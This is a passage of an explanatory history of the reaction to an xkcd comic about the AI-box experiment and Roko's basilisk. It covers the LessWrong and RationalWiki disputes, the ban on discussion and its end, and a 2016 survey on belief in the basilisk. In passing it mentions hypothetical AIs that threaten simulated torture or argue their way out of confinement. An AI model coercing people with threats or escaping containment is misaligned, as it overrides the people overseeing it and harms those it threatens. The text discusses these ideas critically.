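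Yudkowsky is right about the theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* describes TDT as a way of representing uncertainty about "correlated computational processes", with the decision-maker as one of them. The theory covers how choices are correlated and doesn't specify whose pain you should care about. Under TDT, you should cooperate with your copy in the prisoner's dilemma even if you care nothing for the copy. The idea that a copy of you is you comes from Yudkowsky's separate views on personal identity. Roko's threat draws on both, and RationalWiki attributed both to TDT, which made it look as if anyone who accepted the decision theory had to fear for their simulated self.

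Whether the mistake was malicious is a separate question. Kruel replied on LessWrong that this was "a huge exaggeration", and supported his reply with quotations, including one from LessWrong's wiki entry on TDT and one from Roko. A user called Document pointed out that Kruel had left out what came immediately after the Roko quotation, and that Roko was plainly not saying what Kruel took him to say. Another reader, Kyre, had been startled to think that Yudkowsky wrote the passage, until others explained that it was Roko's. TobyBartels agreed that the quotation was incomplete, since Roko had said that one could reason this way but had not recommended it.

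TobyBartels also thought that RationalWiki's editors might simply have misread Roko, which would make their sentence mistaken but not malicious. This is the fairest reading of the evidence. A later version of their article covers copies of people and TDT under separate headings, and its editors write that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky presents the basilisk as true. Even in November 2014, one LessWrong reader thought the article was not nearly as bad as Yudkowsky claimed, though it might have improved since he complained.

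Within days of the comic, Kruel gave up the dispute in a LessWrong post, *Breaking the vicious cycle* (Kruel, 2014). He denied ever misrepresenting anyone on purpose, but thought it very likely that his posts contained misrepresentations because he had written most of them in a hurry. He offered to place a statement endorsed by MIRI at the top of any of them. He had also sometimes tried to correct specific problems on RationalWiki, but found it hard to make edits that would both survive there and satisfy the people who felt offended. Yudkowsky offered a fresh start if Kruel added a notice of regret to his posts, or mutual silence if he deleted his site and withdrew from the subject. Kruel removed many posts and added a softened notice to his site, which Yudkowsky provisionally accepted as a sign of good faith. Neither man returned to the question of what RationalWiki had got wrong about TDT.

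### The removal and return of the November reply

The moderators of r/xkcd removed the November reply under the forum's third rule, "Be nice", which forbids deliberately inflammatory or antagonistic posts. They also deleted most of the replies beneath it. In a notice that a LessWrong reader copied into the thread there, the moderators pointed out that the comic did not mention RationalWiki and objected to Yudkowsky bringing a "personal vendetta" into the forum. Another LessWrong reader likewise complained that the comment was twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki when nobody had brought it up. In Yudkowsky's defence, many people who looked up Munroe's joke would find RationalWiki's article first.

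Readers could still find the removed text on Yudkowsky's Reddit profile and in a copy on a text-sharing site. An edited version later reappeared in the thread, along with much of the discussion. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky called the moderators' rule "a fine upstanding policy" and wrote that he fully agreed with it.

He also posted on xkcd's forum, but LessWrong readers described that post only briefly. IlyaShpitser paraphrased it as "But we are doing math!" and thought this had little to do with why people found the basilisk funny. Someone in the thread also complained that he mentioned "Newcomb-like problems", a term almost no outsider would understand, for puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. Philosophers study these problems seriously, as Yudkowsky had explained in August, but people who came from the comic would have needed the longer explanation.

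## How did LessWrong readers react, and what changed afterwards?

On the day the comic appeared, a LessWrong user called FiftyTwo posted a link to it and guessed that it would bring the forum "a fair bit of traffic". The thread, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, grew to 234 comments. Someone asked whether visitor numbers had risen, but nobody gave any figures. Most readers assumed new visitors were coming and argued about what those visitors would think of LessWrong.

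### Was the joke fair?

One regular xkcd reader was "mildly annoyed" by the strip because many people would now first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside "an unimportant, extremely speculative idea", with Munroe telling them to make fun of it. A user called tegid replied that Munroe treats plenty of obscure problems this way. Someone answered that treating a problem lightly was fine, but that Munroe had tied a serious problem to a much less worthwhile one and presented it as something to mock.

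Others thought the joke was not xkcd's best but no worse than usual. MugaSofer found it unfunny. A user called sediment agreed that it was up to xkcd's normal standard, but criticized it for that reason.

The complaint is fair about the title text but less fair about the strip, whose panels never mention the basilisk. LessWrong members had also discussed boxed AIs that threaten simulated torture before Roko posted, so Munroe didn't invent the connection. But the annoyed reader was right that the basilisk would draw the attention. Even on LessWrong, it took up far more of the thread than boxing did. One reader called this a missed opportunity, because Munroe had raised the dangers of superintelligence with a huge audience, but people were having the same argument about the basilisk "for the trillionth time".

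Another reader found the hurt feelings ironic in a community that disapproved of oversensitive activists on Tumblr. Vaniver replied that many LessWrong users weren't touchy. TobyBartels pointed out that most activists aren't either, and that people only notice the touchy ones.

One reader was grateful for the affair because they had idealised Yudkowsky "to an unhealthy degree", and the basilisk had helped them see that he was human. Vulture, who had been through something similar, thought it might be useful for people to see Yudkowsky "sort of punctured", though it must be awful for him.

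### How should Yudkowsky have answered?

A user called thakil thought that Yudkowsky's angry replies made him look bad, even if he was right to be angry, and that he should sound amused instead. In a reply thakil drafted for him, Yudkowsky admits that he overreacted, says that everyone has bad moments on the internet, and invites people to read his more sensible work. According to thakil, long rebuttals publicise attacks that many people have never heard of and make an apology look grudging.

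The tone of thakil's draft is good, but it has Yudkowsky say that he never took the basilisk seriously, while some members did, and anyone could have compared that with his angry comment from 2010. Ishaan suggested that Yudkowsky instead apologize by saying that he trains himself to take strange ideas seriously, that he had thought there might be a risk and acted quickly, and that he had turned out to be wrong. The apology would add that such embarrassing mistakes are better than keeping quiet about a real threat for fear of looking silly. TobyBartels objected that Yudkowsky had not believed in the threat even in 2010. That is true of Roko's own scenario, but Yudkowsky did think some danger was possible, so Ishaan's version is closer to the record than thakil's.

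Ilya Shpitser wanted everyone involved to agree on a simple message and repeat it relentlessly. It had three points:

- The original response was an overreaction.
- It is sensible to remove things that trigger anxiety, and the basilisk did that for some people.
- There is serious decision theory behind the thought experiment, just as there is quantum mechanics behind Schrödinger's half-dead cat.

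Shpitser added a warning not to lie on the internet. Vaniver liked the message enough to post it in xkcd's forum, with credit. The message is short and a stranger could follow it, but it leaves out Yudkowsky's fear that some variant of the argument might work. A critic who knew the 2010 comment would have raised that immediately.

Somebody else proposed that MIRI raise money by selling plush basilisks. When people said that LessWrong was terrified of the basilisk, members could agree and offer to sell them one. Several readers said they would buy it. Another protested that the community's mascot was a paperclip, after the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. ThisSpaceAvailable suggested that it would be more fitting to send a basilisk to everyone who *didn't* give money. The plan was flawed as public relations because critics were already accusing MIRI of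 using the basilisk to get donations, and selling the toy would have made the accusation true.

Brillyant doubted that any answer from Yudkowsky could succeed. People would think he had something to hide if he kept quiet, but a reply would give his critics what they wanted. Joking would make him seem unrepentant, and he would seem to be taking it too seriously if he was solemn. Lumifer replied that Yudkowsky could lose in many ways, some much worse than others. Another reader had advised Yudkowsky not to engage, both this time and the time before.

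Richard Kennaway had no patience with concerns about reputation. He wrote that a person sometimes has to stand up and say "these are the facts, you are wrong", and "damn the consequences". Someone found that an odd slogan for a forum known for its utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences. Kennaway explained that he was exaggerating and meant that getting the facts out mattered most, and that worrying about reputation would do harm. He would also excuse a lot of arrogance "in someone who has something to be arrogant about". Another reader, thakil, thought a newcomer who read Yudkowsky's reply might come to doubt RationalWiki but would hardly want to read more Yudkowsky.

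Kennaway's advice ran into a practical problem. The moderators of r/xkcd had removed the November reply for its tone, so its bluntness made the facts harder to find for a while. The calmer August reply did better, at least with people who already liked LessWrong. JoshuaFox said it cleared things up for him, and FiftyTwo wanted to repost it as an article with less sarcasm. We can't tell from this what would have persuaded an ordinary xkcd reader, because nearly all the people giving advice were LessWrong members guessing how outsiders would react.

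### Was the ban the real problem?

Jiro thought that advice about tone missed the point, because "it's hard to polish a turd". He said Yudkowsky should allow free discussion of the basilisk and deny that it, or anything like it, could put a person in danger from a future AI. AlexMennen said that Yudkowsky had already denied this many times. Someone replied that a denial looks insincere while the ban on discussion stands. Kennaway remarked that Jiro was really complaining that Yudkowsky disagreed with him, and Jiro accepted this.

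Yudkowsky still thought that some argument related to Roko's might be dangerous, so he could not honestly have given the denial Jiro wanted. But he could have lifted the ban without changing his mind about that.

V_V thought that, because of the ban, Yudkowsky had no right to complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki. ThisSpaceAvailable replied that a person who helps cause something can still object to it. V_V answered that Yudkowsky was at least partly responsible. These positions are compatible, since Yudkowsky was responsible for the lack of a better account on his own forum even though RationalWiki's editors were responsible for their own mistakes.

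By then, readers were unsure whether the ban on discussing the basilisk was still in force. One pointed out that the thread was still up, but another remembered posts disappearing earlier that year. TobyBartels concluded that discussion was now allowed and somebody just needed to announce it. Yudkowsky replied "Not especially" and said the thread had survived because he was "feeling too lethargic to delete it". He told people to discuss the basilisk somewhere else, but made an exception for anything the moderators of r/xkcd would allow under their rule about being nice. He joked that future superintelligences evidently simulate people who discuss the basilisk and condemn them to an eternity of forum posts about it.

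This was about the worst position he could have taken. Critics could still say that LessWrong banned the subject, yet anyone could read an argument about it there. For most people, "somewhere else" also meant RationalWiki. The ban also still hampered discussion. When Jiro tried to repair the argument for the basilisk, wedrifid said that Jiro didn't understand acausal trade but wasn't to blame, because the posts explaining it "were suppressed". RowanE asked Jiro to think "long and hard" about whether anyone should try to repair the basilisk.

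Yudkowsky had also been banning people from LessWrong's Facebook group. One commenter said that they and several other members had lost access without warning a few months earlier, and that all of them had taken part in threads about Slate's article. Yudkowsky explained that he had only just discovered the group, had heard that it was giving people a terrible impression, and had removed everyone he saw making more than one stupid comment, including the "hur hur basilisk mockery" crowd. Another banned member, who had wondered for months what they had done wrong, asked what the stupid comment was and whether there was an "atonement procedure". Yudkowsky may have had good reasons for clearing out the group, but people banned without explanation after discussing the basilisk were bound to think that was why.

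### The end of the ban

Several people in the thread had asked for a plain account of the basilisk on LessWrong. One wanted an article on the site's wiki, preferably by Yudkowsky, but was afraid to write it because other members might keep deleting and restoring it. This reader thought the author should be a respected member of "Team Shut Up About The Basilisk Already".

The page appeared in October 2015, eleven months after the comic. Bensinger announced it in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, where he wrote that the ban "isn't in effect anymore" and that people were welcome to send anyone curious to LessWrong. Moderators could still delete particularly poor discussions. The page collected Yudkowsky's 2010 comment and his August reply, which had been hard to find among old threads.

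There is little evidence that the comic caused these changes. Bensinger was responding to Slate, RationalWiki and the sites that copied them, and his post does not mention xkcd. The wiki page mentions the comic in only one sentence. Yudkowsky had also begun to explain himself in public and admit mistakes before the comic appeared. The comic may have added to the pressure, but nobody involved has said so on record.

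Commenters under Bensinger's post disagreed about whether the ban had proved that censorship backfires. One argued that we only hear about failed censorship, so a famous failure is poor evidence about how often it works. The commenter gave the example of a bot that had deleted every post about Tesla from a large Reddit forum for over a year before anyone noticed. This is a good objection to a general rule against deleting things, but it does little to defend Yudkowsky, because he had announced his ban in an angry public comment.

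### Did anyone believe in the basilisk?

Gwern, a well-known LessWrong user, reported that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that outsiders were so confident about who was affected when they didn't know anyone who was. In a discussion of Slate's article, another reader guessed that fewer than ten of the people who knew the argument believed it. More people avoided the subject just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted.

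A 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers provides better evidence, since it included a section on the basilisk. Of those who answered the question about anxiety, 8.8% had felt some about the basilisk, 11.8% had felt some but only because they worry about everything, and 79.4% had felt none. Only 1.8% were worried about it when they took the survey, plus another 3.7% who worry about everything.

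When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people gave an answer other than "I haven't". Of these, 711 (88%) said an hour or less, and 13 said a month or more, including four who said years. These answers are rough, since only 331 people had admitted to any anxiety in the earlier question. But they suggest the basilisk bothered many people briefly and a few badly, which fits Roko's report of one person with terrible nightmares.

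Fewer people believed Roko's argument than were anxious about it. In the survey, 75 people (5.1%) said the argument was correct, 23.1% said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 71.8% said it was wrong. A few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, and the organiser regretted not having asked, as a check, whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. Eight of the 75 had also said that they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. Only about half of the 75 thought that arguments like Roko's were dangerous because of decision theory, which would be odd if they all really expected an AI to torture them.

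The organiser also looked into two popular theories about believers. One was the quip about autism that Slate had repeated. Autistic respondents were more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder raised the chances much more. The other was that MIRI profited from the basilisk. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, and so were people who had worried about it. The organiser suspected that those who had worried about the basilisk donated because they worried about AI in general. Their most common donation was $10, far less than the entire disposable income that Roko's AI would demand.

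The survey's sample was self-selected, and people who feared ridicule could lie or skip the basilisk questions. Only eight, though, skipped the first of these and then answered the question straight after the section. The survey also came six years after Roko's post, and only 13% of respondents still read LessWrong regularly, so it can't show how many members were frightened in 2010. The comic seems to have played a small part in spreading the argument. Asked where they had read it, 3.8% chose xkcd, compared with 19.6% for RationalWiki and 20.2% for Roko's own post. But some of those who chose RationalWiki may have gone there because of the comic.

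Under Bensinger's post, one commenter had argued that belief was the wrong thing to measure, because many LessWrong members who did not believe in the basilisk still thought it was plausible when they should have thought it ridiculous. The commenter said outsiders could fairly mock them for that. Another replied that people who work on safety should guard against unlikely failures, and claimed that German nuclear power stations train even their office staff to avoid paper cuts. The first commenter answered that a safety engineer would ask many experts to check for faults, whereas Yudkowsky had stopped people from looking. The survey gives the first commenter some support, because 13.2% of respondents thought that arguments like Roko's were dangerous at least partly for reasons of decision theory, more than twice the share who thought Roko's argument was correct.

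Ziz LaSota believes Roko's basilisk is real, and it heavily influenced her group's philosophy, according to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*. LaSota came out of the movement around LessWrong, often called the Rationalists. *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (Beam, 2025), published in the New York Times, reports that she and her followers were in jail and six people were dead. *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* (Al-Sibai) reports that LaSota's followers allegedly killed a Border Patrol agent.

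So at least one person seems to have taken the idea very seriously. That doesn't mean the basilisk caused the deaths, and the beliefs of a breakaway group's leader tell us little about what ordinary members believed. Beam also wrote that Rationalists like to talk about the basilisk. A LessWrong reader replied sarcastically that every meetup begins with a prayer to it.

### The basilisk as a case against Yudkowsky

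Shpitser had expected the embarrassment to fade within ten years if MIRI published enough serious research. Eleven years after the comic, reviewers were still bringing up the basilisk. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. That October, New Statesman (2025) said Yudkowsky was "not, however, a serious person". Its evidence included his disreputable connections. Peter Thiel had funded his institute, and Elon Musk and the singer Grimes had bonded over a joke about the basilisk, "a concept that originated on Yudkowsky's forum". This is guilt by association, since Yudkowsky didn't write Roko's post and a joke between two celebrities has no bearing on whether his book is right.

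In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko used the basilisk to criticize people across the AI industry. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic had written that AI might kill everyone, and one put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Burneko noted that one of the two had quit, but argued that most people in the industry who make such predictions keep building AI and want the public to accept it as inevitable. He called this "the basic trick of Roko's Basilisk", because it treats the future as settled and leaves people only to adapt to it.

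That is a reasonable challenge to people who warn about AI while building it, but not to Yudkowsky, whose book argues that nobody should build a superhuman AI. It also doesn't apply to Roko, who offered his argument as a reason not to build the AI it described. Burneko and Yudkowsky agree that people should be able to decide together not to permit a technology that could kill them all.
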